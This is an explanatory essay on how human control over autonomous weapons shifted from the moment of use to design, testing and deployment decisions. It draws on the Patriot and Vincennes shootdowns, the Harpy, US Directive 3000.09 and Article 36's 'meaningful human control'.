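# How human control over autonomous weapons moved from the moment of use to design, testing and deployment decisions

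## Autonomous weapons and the points at which people can control them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select particular targets and apply force to them without further intervention by an operator. Such weapons have been in service for decades, mostly against missiles, radars and warships. Since 2014 governments have discussed how to regulate them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 United Nations treaty, and much of that discussion concerns human control. People who do not approve each attack can still shape what the weapon does by deciding beforehand what it looks for, how well it must work, and where and when to launch it. Governments and lawyers disagree about whether these decisions give people enough control.

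The definition depends on what a weapon does, so a drone, a missile or a gun turret can fall under it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of armed conflict, describes the mechanism in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Sensors measure features of their surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed or radio emissions. The weapon compares these measurements with a target profile, the set of sensor characteristics it treats as a target, and strikes if they match. The person who activates the weapon therefore does not choose, and probably will not know, which object will trigger it, or exactly when and where.

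None of this requires artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons because the victim sets them off. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, takes a narrower view in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Sari argues that a weapon selects a target only if it applies criteria to tell one candidate from another, and that a mine merely reacts.

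A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon when its operator makes all the decisions about targets and force, as a November 2026 explainer by the Turkish news outlet Anews points out. The same aircraft would be one if its software could make those decisions alone. Neither autonomous navigation nor the ability to lock on to a target that a person has already picked is enough to make it an autonomous weapon.

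Software that only recommends targets is also not an autonomous weapon. The American programme Project Maven detects and classifies objects in video and satellite images, and Israel's Habsora system reportedly cross-checks intelligence to suggest targets. In both cases a person makes at least one decision between the software's output and any use of force, and the ICRC likewise treats a human decision-maker as the dividing line. But if that person approves whatever the software proposes without scrutiny, the system may fall outside the definition even though the software has in effect chosen the target.

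### From design to strike

Israel Aerospace Industries' Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target. Sari uses the manufacturer's material to describe how it works. The crew sends the Harpy to an area that planners have chosen beforehand, without needing to know where any radar is. It can search there for about two and a half hours, comparing each radar signal it detects with a stored library of known hostile air-defence radars. If a signal matches, the Harpy dives onto the radar and destroys it. If the radar goes silent first, the Harpy automatically breaks off the attack.

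People make decisions at ten points before an autonomous weapon strikes: the target profile, the training data, the interface, the tests, the legal review, the purchase, operator training, mission planning, launch and recall. The order varies between programmes, and some decisions recur when engineers update the weapon.

Every weapon of this type needs a target profile. Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons and civilian harm, calls profiles a technical necessity in *Target profiles* (2020). The Harpy's profile is its library of radar signatures. Someone has to judge that an active hostile air-defence radar is a lawful target, compile signatures that let the sensor recognise this category, and set how certain a match must be before the weapon dives. The Harpy is an easy case because the emission it detects also defines the category.

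Training data matter when a weapon recognises objects by features that its software has learned from examples. The SPICE-250, a guided munition from the Israeli company Rafael, uses deep learning to recognise types of target in camera images. The features it has learned are only proxies for the legally relevant ones. A rocket launcher and a lorry may look alike from the air, and the weapon's reliability depends on how well the features distinguish them. Whoever chooses the training examples therefore partly decides what the weapon will later treat as a target. Human Rights Watch warns that developers' biases can enter through this choice.

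The interface determines what the crew can see and do. American policy (annotated in Scharre, 2023) requires that trained operators can readily understand the interface. It must also show which actions the operators perform and which the system performs, and report the system's status.

Tests show how predictable the weapon's behaviour is. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), American testers must try such weapons in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. They must test again if machine learning changes how the system operates. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports a similar requirement for all states to test weapons in realistic and variable environments. A weapon can perform better in peacetime trials than in war, when an enemy will try to hack, jam or deceive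 it.

In a legal review, or weapons review, a state checks before first use that its forces can use the weapon lawfully. Procurement gets less attention, although it often determines what users can do later. UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, published a note by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute for a meeting in March 2026. The note describes procurement as the phase in which states specify how people and the machine will interact, and in which they also conduct legal reviews and assurance. If a buyer leaves a recall link out of the specification, its crews may have no means of stopping the weapon.

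Operators then have to learn what the weapon can and cannot do. A crew that does not know which signals the library contains cannot judge which areas are safe to search. Mission planners draw the search area, set the time limit and check what else in the area might match the profile. They may also decide how much to delegate to the weapon. Rafael says the user's own policy and rules of engagement determine whether a SPICE-250 may strike another object when it cannot find its assigned target.

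A Harpy strike needs no human decision after launch. Whether people can recall an autonomous weapon depends on its design. The ICRC wants users to be able to monitor the weapon and deactivate it in time, and wants the weapon to destroy or neutralise itself if its design does not allow this. The Harpy's automatic break-off resembles recall, but engineers wrote that rule before launch, and no person applies it in flight.

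### Control in use, control in advance and the loop

Nine of the ten points come before the weapon acts. Control at these points, through design, training, testing, approval and launch decisions, is control in advance. Control in use means approving, supervising or stopping an attack while the weapon is operating. Recall is the only example of it on the list. The list omits approval of each attack because a weapon that waits for approval is not autonomous.

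An older vocabulary describes only the human's role at the moment of attack. A human "in the loop" must approve each attack, a human "on the loop" watches and can stop it, and a human is "out of the loop" if the weapon needs neither. The Congressional Research Service also counts fire-and-forget missiles as "in the loop" because a person has picked their target, even though they may need no further human input after launch. The phrase therefore does not guarantee that somebody can call the missile back. A human on the loop may also have little control if the weapon selects and strikes targets faster than a supervisor can react.

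The vocabulary also leaves out earlier decisions. The Harpy's crew is "out of the loop" during the dive, but people have already compiled the signature library, tested the weapon and chosen the search area. How much control those decisions provide depends on how well people can predict the conditions in which the weapon will be used. A planner who sets a search area in the morning has to predict what will be in it that afternoon, and the ICRC points out that such predictions become less reliable as the area grows, the operation lengthens and the situation changes more quickly.

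### The three legal duties

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, imposes three main duties on those who attack:

- Distinction: they must tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. They must also spare fighters who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight.
- Proportionality: they must not launch an attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
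- Precautions: they must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that reduce civilian harm, and cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

Each duty depends on circumstances that can change after launch. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time but returns to purely civilian use before the strike. A sensor may register the same bus throughout, even though its legal status has changed. Tanks, warships and military radars pose less of a problem because they are military objectives by nature, and their status does not change from hour to hour. The ICRC would therefore restrict autonomous weapons to such targets. Proportionality is harder to judge in advance, since civilians may be near a lawful target at one moment and gone the next.

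Lawyers usually read these duties as applying to people. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, places several of the precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC adds that states and armed groups are abstract entities, so they can apply the law only through human decisions. It also argues that the judgements involve context and values, which no numerical formula fully captures. In this view, people may hand technical tasks to a machine but must themselves determine whether an attack is lawful.

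Sari accepts that the law binds people but denies that it dictates which tools they use to comply. One rule requires attackers who are in doubt to presume that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is civilian. He argues that a machine that holds fire whenever its confidence drops below a set level would implement that presumption. The test is whether a reasonable commander would accept that level and whether the machine performs the task well enough. He is much more cautious about proportionality, and reports near-universal agreement that present AI systems cannot make the judgements it requires.

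### Who selects the target

A crew that launches a Harpy is attacking a class of objects, hostile radars in a certain area. Whether the crew or the weapon selects the radar that is hit depends on what "selection" means. In NATO doctrine, target selection is a long process of narrowing down. Political leaders approve sets of targets, intelligence staff develop candidates, lawyers and commanders validate and rank them, and somebody confirms the target's identity just before the strike. People and the weapon share selection if the term covers this whole process, but the weapon does it alone if the term means only the last step, picking out one particular radar.

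Existing weapons blur the boundary. CNAS (2021) describes munitions that release smaller guided submunitions over a concentrated group of targets. Operators select the group, and each submunition then selects one target within it. In *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a statement to the United Nations expert group on these weapons, the United States uses the example of a missile that can select and engage enemy tanks to ask whether the concern is the type of weapon or the way people use it. An operator may fire the same missile at a tank she has already found or release it to attack any tank in a search area. She leaves the choice of tank to the missile only in the second case.

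The expert group's own drafts have tried to define which weapons count as autonomous. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target". A draft of June 2026, which Sari quotes, adds that a weapon still counts as autonomous if a person has determined the set of potential targets or their characteristics. It does not count if the people planning or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". The draft does not specify how large or scattered a group can be before it becomes a class. Its wording was also still provisional, because the group did not adopt its final report until 4 September 2026, as its chair told a United Nations meeting.

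The answer affects when someone must verify the target. For the ICRC, the attack begins at activation, so the user must make sure at that moment that every possible strike will be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. This is feasible only under strict limits on targets, place and time. Sari replies that the duty concerns the particular object that the weapon is about to hit. He divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the target in law, and confirming that this object is the one to strike. A Harpy crew can classify the target in law before launch but cannot complete the last task, because there is not yet a particular radar to confirm. Sari concludes that if only people may make legal assessments, no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful, a position the ICRC does not take.

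Sari's reading fits the treaty better, since the treaty refers to verifying "the objectives to be attacked". That reading also makes the lawfulness of a strike depend heavily on the machine's performance, which people have to establish beforehand by testing. The two views lead to similar practice for the Harpy, because hostile military radars are the sort of target the ICRC would allow. The views differ on a weapon sent to find civilian-type trucks that soldiers have taken over. The ICRC would rule this out, because fleeing civilians may be driving the same kind of truck. Sari would ask whether the weapon could tell the soldiers' trucks from the civilians' well enough, and whether a person could feasibly do it better.

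### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Suppose a Harpy destroys a civilian radar because its library contains a wrong signature. Responsibility concerns whose task it was and who is to blame, perhaps the engineer who compiled the library or the planner who failed to check what else was transmitting in the area. Accountability means having to explain one's decisions to somebody who can impose consequences, such as a superior officer, an inquiry or a court. Liability is the legal consequence, such as a criminal sentence or a duty to pay compensation. A commander may be accountable for the strike without being criminally liable for an error she could not have foreseen.

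In its statement *Box V* (2026), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots welcomed draft United Nations wording under which people cannot transfer responsibility or accountability to machines. That principle rules out blaming the weapon but does not specify which of the many people involved should be held responsible. If none of them sufficiently controlled or foresaw the harm, there may be what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

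## Before 2012: air-defence weapons that fired under human supervision

Navies and armies relied on controls set before a weapon was used for more than thirty years before governments began to debate the practice. They did so mostly in air defence, where a crew may have only seconds to respond to an incoming missile. The Phalanx, an American ship-mounted gun, and the Patriot, an American land-based missile battery, could both find, classify and fire at targets while their crews watched. Engineers and commanders had already decided what the weapons would treat as a threat.

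### Phalanx

In 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with low-flying missiles, and navies worried that their defences reacted too slowly. The US Navy developed the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that is a ship's last defence against missiles. It entered service in 1980. *Meaning-less Human Control*, by the international relations scholars Bode and Watts (2021), reports that its makers had built more than 850 Phalanxes for over twenty countries by 2017.

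Air-defence weapons of this kind generally have two modes. In manual mode, an operator authorises each launch. In automatic mode, the crew switches the weapon on and supervises it. Sari notes that the Phalanx can then search for objects, assess which are threats, track them, fire and check whether it has destroyed them, all without operator input. The target profile in such systems consists largely of programmed limits on speed and path. If several objects match it, the software selects which to engage first.

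Bode and Watts give a reaction time of about six seconds, from detection to firing, for several comparable weapons, including the Dutch Goalkeeper and the French Crotale. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers about two kilometres in that time. A former US Navy fighter pilot points out in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that even a fully attentive person needs roughly half a second to see a problem and act on it, and this delay is why militaries let some defensive weapons launch by themselves. The crew can still stop such a weapon, but they have very little time to judge whether they should. Their more useful choices come earlier, when they decide whether to switch to automatic mode, in which waters, and with what limits.

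### Patriot's automatic mode

The US Army first fielded Patriot in January 1984. Patriot covers a much larger area than a ship's gun, and two operators control a battery's fire from a van. In semi-automatic mode, it does not fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, and the operator can also abort a missile in flight.

Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, draws on more than 35 years of work with the system, much of it as a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory. One of the manufacturer's engineers told him that the control logic for Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping a Soviet nuclear attack at the edge of space. Hardly anything else flies at that height, and commanders would accept a high risk of error in a nuclear war. Patriot works in lower airspace, where it is much easier to mistake one object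 for another.

Patriot classifies the objects it tracks by how they fly, where they came from, whether they keep to the agreed air routes, and whether they answer an identification signal. It shows operators each object's classification as a symbol, and they have to look further for the evidence behind it.

At first the Army told its Patriot units not to use automatic mode. That changed after engineers began upgrading the system in 1988 to intercept short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to manage each step. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. According to official figures, Patriot destroyed 79 per cent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel. A congressional report later put the true figure below 9 per cent. The Army was confident in the system, so it assigned less experienced crews to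 it and gave them less training.

Since 1987, American law has barred missile-defence systems from using lethal fire without an "affirmative human decision", a phrase that nobody has defined. In Hawley's experience, the rule had little effect on how engineers built these systems or how crews used them, because officials considered it met if there was "a warm body" at the controls.

### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

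In the first days of the Iraq war, a British Tornado was returning with another aircraft to its base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), ground crew had checked the Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment before the flight and found it working. IFF equipment is a transponder that answers a coded radio query to show that an aircraft is friendly. The Tornado's transponder later failed, most likely because it lost power, and no warning appeared in the cockpit.

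A Patriot crew in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was heading for them. They sent an IFF query and received no answer. Their rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they launched a missile. It hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet and killed the pilot and navigator.

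A person decided to fire, and according to an account Bode and Watts cite, that person was a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training. But the target profile behind the symbol was too broad. Programmers had based it on the many types of anti-radiation missile in use around the world, and a Tornado descending with a silent transponder fitted it. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. However, a very exact profile will miss a real missile that flies a little slower or at a different angle.

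The crew had about a minute to decide, according to the board. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The board's figure is probably better, because the board had witness statements from both countries and Hawley mentions his figure only in passing. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained them to fire early and trust the system, and their training had concentrated on generic threats rather than false alarms.

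They also could not easily ask for help, because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board listed "autonomous" operation among the causes, by which it meant this isolation, not the weapon's automatic mode. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used, although a transponder without power might not have answered that either.

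The board named eight contributory factors, most of which were in place before the symbol appeared. One was the air routes, which planners had drawn up without considering where the Patriots were. The board found that the Patriot crew had followed their rules of engagement, and it blamed no individual in its published summary. A British minister told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame" (Hansard, 2004).

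### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

Three days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 south of Najaf. The pilot fired first and disabled the battery with a radar-seeking missile, as the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* reported. Nobody on the ground was hurt. Another crew had mistaken the Tornado for the same kind of missile.

Commanders now wanted a further check before Patriot fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no missile could launch until somebody returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April the system reported an incoming ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer controlling several batteries from battalion level, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare. But because the batteries were in automatic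 mode, the system fired from the first available launcher once it was ready. The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or had forgotten.

The interceptor destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White, who was flying back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). Hawley (2017) wrote that radar interference had created a false track and that the interceptor's seeker, finding no ballistic missile, locked on to the aircraft instead. But his 2007 report described the F/A-18 itself as misclassified, as did the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, which warned that the data are often too thin to establish exact causes. In both versions, the software reported a ballistic missile that did not exist.

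The standby rule was meant to restore human control at the moment of use. It failed because, in the mode then set, an order to get ready also worked as an order to fire, and only someone who remembered which mode was set could tell. Semi-automatic mode would have required a separate authorisation to fire.

The operators could still have aborted the missile in flight. An Army board decided that they had enough evidence to do so and recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director. Hawley thought this unfair because he believed the board was judging with hindsight and the crews had done what the Army taught them to do. He does not record whether the Army issued the reprimand. The recommended reprimand is the only penalty for an individual that either he or the British board mentions. It was aimed at an officer who had misunderstood the automation, a pattern later writers call a "moral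 crumple zone".

### What the Army knew before the war

After the shootdowns, the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent much of 2004 on the question. In his 2007 report, Hawley concluded that the operators' mistakes stemmed from decisions that designers, programmers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

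Repeated tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Engineers did not fully correct this in later software, and the Army's training did not warn operators about it. Operators were expected to catch the errors, but no test had checked whether they could. Test officials treated the crew's performance as secondary and relied largely on questionnaires to assess it. The Army's own inquiry criticised training by "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with so little preparation.

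The identification problem was also known. A 2003 Army briefing, described in *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003), acknowledged that too few aircraft had been positively identified in past exercises and recommended operating Patriot manually. The Defense Science Board had seen the same poor identification friend or foe (IFF) performance in training exercises and was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it.

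Hawley has a stake in this account because the 2003 shootdowns bore out the warning against relying on automatic mode that he made in a paper he drafted in 1992. But the diagnosis does not depend on him alone, since the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also criticised the software, the training and the crews' trust in the system.

The panel's figures also show that a system can make very few errors per sortie while a large share of its engagements are mistaken. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war, and Patriot units mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft, or roughly one per 20,000 sorties. But Patriot units engaged only eleven targets in all, the other nine being Iraqi ballistic missiles, so 18 per cent of their engagements were against friendly aircraft. A tester who counted errors per sortie would have thought the system very safe, but a commander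 judging whether the next "missile" was real would have needed to know the share of engagements that were mistaken. That share depends on how many friendly aircraft are in the sky and cannot be measured on a test range alone.

The Air Force's first remedy after the F/A-18's loss was to bar Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get that permission, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. No more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction was never tested against one.

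Later the Army added oversight to the chain of command and began teaching crews to question the computer's classifications. The Defense Science Board wanted new software, displays and training that would give operators more control. But when a unit tested upgraded software after training in 2005 and 2006, mistaken engagements like those in Iraq were still "all-too-frequent", in Hawley's words. Ten years later he reported that such errors still occurred in tests and that training was not much longer than before.

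### The Vincennes, 3 July 1988

The American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, killing all 290 people on board, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar, computers and missiles. The airliner had taken off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both civilian and military aircraft. The crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter and, by the American account, sent repeated warnings that went unanswered. The captain decided to fire at 10:51, about four minutes after the flight appeared on the ship's radar.

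Bode and Watts base their account partly on the Pentagon's investigation. One of the crew's worst errors was to tell the captain that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might, when the system showed it climbing. A senior officer could have checked the display but did not. The captain also did not know that Aegis had given the flight a new track number and reassigned the old one to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. The investigators found that Aegis had worked as designed, since it could not identify types of aircraft and left that to people. They considered stress a likely cause of the crew's mistakes.

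The people who made this decision had more time than either Patriot crew and still got it wrong. That counts against the idea that a human decision just before firing is a sufficient safeguard, though it does not show that such decisions are useless. The nearby frigate USS Sides had the same radar data but no Aegis, and its captain held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter. Specialists on the Sides identified the aircraft's civilian transponder code at almost the moment the Vincennes fired.

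Earlier decisions had also narrowed the captain's judgement. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors, after the Stark's captain chose not to engage it. The United States then gave commanders in the Gulf more freedom to fire first. Engineers had designed the system that renumbered the track. Afterwards, the Navy spent seven years on research and changed the Aegis displays.

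The display showed that the airliner was climbing, but the crew did not trust it enough, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado trusted its display too much. Operators therefore have to know when the machine is likely to be wrong, and they can learn this only if designers and testers find out and tell them.

### A norm nobody announced

Bode and Watts argue that air defence has changed what militaries consider acceptable human control. They examined 28 systems, used by at least 60 countries, and studied the failures of four, including the systems that shot down airliners over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020. Each upgrade automated a few more tasks, so operators went from controlling the weapon to monitoring it. They had little to do most of the time, but their job was almost impossible in an emergency. This arrangement became normal through use, without any government announcing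 it as policy, and Bode and Watts fear that it will undercut any stricter standard that states negotiate.

They accept that design limits and restrictions on use matter, but regard control at the moment of attack as decisive. In their view, operators need to understand how the weapon chooses targets, know what is happening around it, and have the time and ability to question its output. By that test, a Patriot crew had very little control when it had a minute to decide, a symbol on a screen to judge by, and a poor radio link.

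Bode and Watts have stronger evidence about practice than about the norm. Their catalogue relies on public sources, often manufacturers' own material, and they acknowledge that the existence of an automatic mode does not show how often crews use it. They also chose their four cases because something had gone wrong. The response to the Patriot shootdowns partly contradicts the idea of quiet acceptance, since the Air Force imposed severe restrictions and official reviewers asked for more human control. But the Army kept the automatic mode and changed its training only modestly, as Bode and Watts would expect.

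The usual reply is that these weapons are a special case because they defend a ship, a base or a limited area against objects too fast for people to respond to. Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, took this view in 2020. It reasoned that the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seem to remain under meaningful human control because they work within tight limits in fairly controlled settings, target munitions rather than people, and let a human override them. Sari notes that militaries have used such weapons where there were few civilians. Hawley, despite his criticism, accepts that a large salvo of ballistic missiles would overwhelm a crew that tried to approve each shot.

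This defence works well for the Phalanx in open water but less well for Patriot, which was in Iraq and Kuwait in 2003 to stop ballistic missiles and had no general air-defence role. Eight of its nine interceptions were confirmed, and the ninth was probably successful. But the airspace was full of friendly aircraft, and one of them could match the profile Patriot used to identify missiles. Its designers intended it to be aimed at munitions, but the three people it killed were in aircraft that the software had classified as munitions or, in Hawley's later version of the F/A-18 case, had not recognised at all.

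## 2012 to 2016: two formulas for human control

On 21 November 2012 the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Human Rights Watch called it the first policy any country had announced on fully autonomous weapons in its *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013). The directive requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Five months later Article 36 proposed a different standard, "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Most later arguments about human control start from one of these two phrases.

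### The Pentagon's directive

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets. If its operators can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, it is a human-supervised autonomous weapon. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. It may find and track potential targets, suggest which to hit first, and steer itself to the selected target.

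Some homing munitions lock on only after launch, when the crew can no longer confirm what the seeker has found. The directive counts them as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures maximize the chance that the seeker will detect only the chosen targets.

The Pentagon did not define "appropriate". The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) explained that the word is flexible because no single level of judgement suits every context. The central rule also applies to design. It requires engineers to build weapons that allow people to exercise judgement, but it does not require anyone to approve each target. The Washington think tank CSIS points out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy.

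Much of the text aims to prevent "unintended engagements", in which a weapon hits people or objects that its operators did not mean to attack, or causes more civilian harm than the law and the commander's intent allow. The possible causes it lists include coding errors, jamming, decoys, hacking and misunderstandings between crew and machine. Most of the duties meant to prevent them fall before use:

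| Stage | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Design | Engineers add safeties and protection against tampering. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, report the system's status, and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The weapon must finish an engagement within the time its commander intended, or else stop or ask for further input. |
| Testing | Testers try the weapon in realistic conditions against adaptive opponents and look for unexpected behaviour. After any later change they check that the safety features still work. |
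| Training | The armed services write procedures, certify that operators understand the weapon, and review the training periodically. |
| Legal review | Lawyers check that the weapon is consistent with domestic and international law. |
| Use | Commanders and operators take appropriate care and follow the law of war, the safety rules and the rules of engagement. They use the weapon only in ways consistent with its design, testing and approval. |

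Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, find two kinds of control in the directive: "control-by-design" and a "finger on the button", meaning a person's power to end an engagement that is going wrong. They base the second on the rule that a weapon must finish an engagement in time or else stop by itself or ask for input. But that rule is itself a design requirement, and it gives a person a role only if the weapon asks for input. Human-supervised weapons are the only class for which the directive guarantees operators the power to intervene.

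### Senior review and the weapons that skip it

Three classes of weapon need only the Pentagon's ordinary procurement approval:

- Semi-autonomous weapons. If one is mounted on an uncrewed vehicle and loses its communications link, it must not start selecting its own targets.
- Human-supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against attacks that are very fast or come in large numbers. They may not select people as targets.
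- Autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, such as some forms of electronic attack.

The under secretaries of defence for policy and for acquisition and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve any other autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. Before development, they examine the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, the interface, procedures and training must have "demonstrated the capability" to let people exercise appropriate judgement. The directive does not cover some weapons, including mines, unguided munitions and systems for cyber operations.

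The exemption for local defence covers the Phalanx, and Patriot when it guards a base. The senior review requires a demonstration that would address the lack of crew testing that preceded the Patriot shootdowns, but exempt weapons do not go through that review. The general rules on testing, interfaces and training still apply to them.

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the requirements of the senior review, apart from the legal review, in cases of "urgent military operational need", which the directive does not define. The waiver covers only the senior review and its checklist. The general duties to test the weapon, design it for human judgement and use it with care appear elsewhere in the directive, and the waiver clause does not mention them. Firlej and Taeihagh therefore go further than the text when they conclude that only the legal review still binds in an emergency. The waiver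 can, however, remove the independent check that somebody has carried out the general duties.

### Article 36 and the individual attack

Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) responded to British policy. In March 2013 a defence minister had promised Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". But a 2011 doctrine note from the Ministry of Defence described a drone that looks for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. According to the note, letting the drone fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and would be "entirely legal" if the system could be shown to assess the legal principles properly.

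Article 36 wanted to know what the minister's promise ruled out. Somebody always sets some of a weapon's mission parameters, so if that were enough, every autonomous weapon would be under human control. Article 36 therefore set at least three further requirements. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, the aim of the mission, the likely effects of the weapon, and why any specific object has been suggested as a target. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

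These requirements apply to each attack. One attack may include several target objects, but control stops being meaningful if the weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need timely consideration of the target, the surroundings and the effects.

Richard Moyes, the organisation's managing partner, explained this choice of unit in a background paper, Article 36 (2016), for a United Nations meeting of experts. The law of armed conflict requires people to judge the lawfulness of each attack. If they judged only a whole campaign, they might approve one that looked lawful overall but contained many unlawful strikes. Moyes feared that autonomous weapons would encourage armed forces to describe ever larger operations as a single attack, so people would still make legal judgements but know less and less about what they were judging.

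Moyes argued, as the ICRC does, that a larger area and a longer mission make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict, and so reduce control. He added that the commander's aims may change after launch. He also noted that a large area of sea may be easier to understand than a small area on land.

Article 36 also thought national weapons reviews were not enough, because reviewers judge a new weapon by rules about attacks, and the weapon may change what counts as an attack. The United States had much more confidence in such reviews. At the same meeting, its delegate Meier (2016) proposed a non-binding document on how states could best conduct them, in *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*.

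Critics objected that "meaningful" is vague. Article 36 accepted that the word was a placeholder, but answered that states would still have to decide what kind of control is necessary if the word were "appropriate" or "sufficient". A bigger difficulty is that the law does not define how large an attack can be, so the requirement for a decision on each attack is only as strict as the definition of an attack. Moyes admitted this, and wanted states to agree on limits because existing law does not set them.

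### What the later papers added

Horowitz and Scharre (2015) took up the phrase in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, written at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Scharre had led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's directive. They started with weapons that armed forces already used without controversy, because they thought states would reject any definition that excluded those weapons. For instance, they considered a pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range to be in control, even though the pilot relies entirely on sensors and computers and a computer then guides the missile.

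Horowitz and Scharre used such cases to argue against a stricter proposal from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns on these weapons. In 2014 the group had called for commanders to have full awareness of the target area and a means of quickly suspending an attack. Horowitz and Scharre replied that commanders have never had perfect awareness, and that for most of history nobody could call back a projectile.

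They concluded that meaningful human control has three elements:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
3. Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and its operators have had proper training.

Horowitz and Scharre accept missiles that nobody can recall after launch because of the role they give to design, testing and training. If trained operators know how a missile behaves in a given environment and where it fails, they can control it by choosing when to fire. In a statement to the 2016 meeting, CNAS (2016) likewise held that control does not require real-time supervision, but added that people must set bounds on autonomy so that a failure does not become a catastrophe.

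This approach relies on existing practice, which may not be a good standard. Horowitz and Scharre include the supervised air-defence systems of at least 30 countries among their examples of effective human control. But they also cite the 2003 Patriot shootdowns as a real case of the "accountability gap", in which a weapon fails and nobody is held responsible. The philosopher Robert Sparrow had raised a similar worry about responsibility in 2007. If Patriot crews lacked the information and training to question the computer, their weapon failed the test that Horowitz and Scharre derived partly from similar weapons.

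Heather Roff, a political scientist, worked with Moyes on a fuller account for the 2016 meeting. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* describes layers of control before, during and after the use of force. Before a war, people exercise control through design, development, acquisition and training. A weapon is predictable only in circumstances that people understand, so designers must also supply guidance and limits on where it can be used. Roff and Moyes doubted that engineers would do this unless states agreed on what kind of control to demand.

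During the fighting, a commander weighs what the weapon will probably do in a particular place against the risk of unwanted harm. Afterwards, those who must answer for the result include the organisations that produced the weapon as well as the commander. Roff and Moyes also accept that where a system works faster than people can react, another system or process may provide the timely intervention they require.

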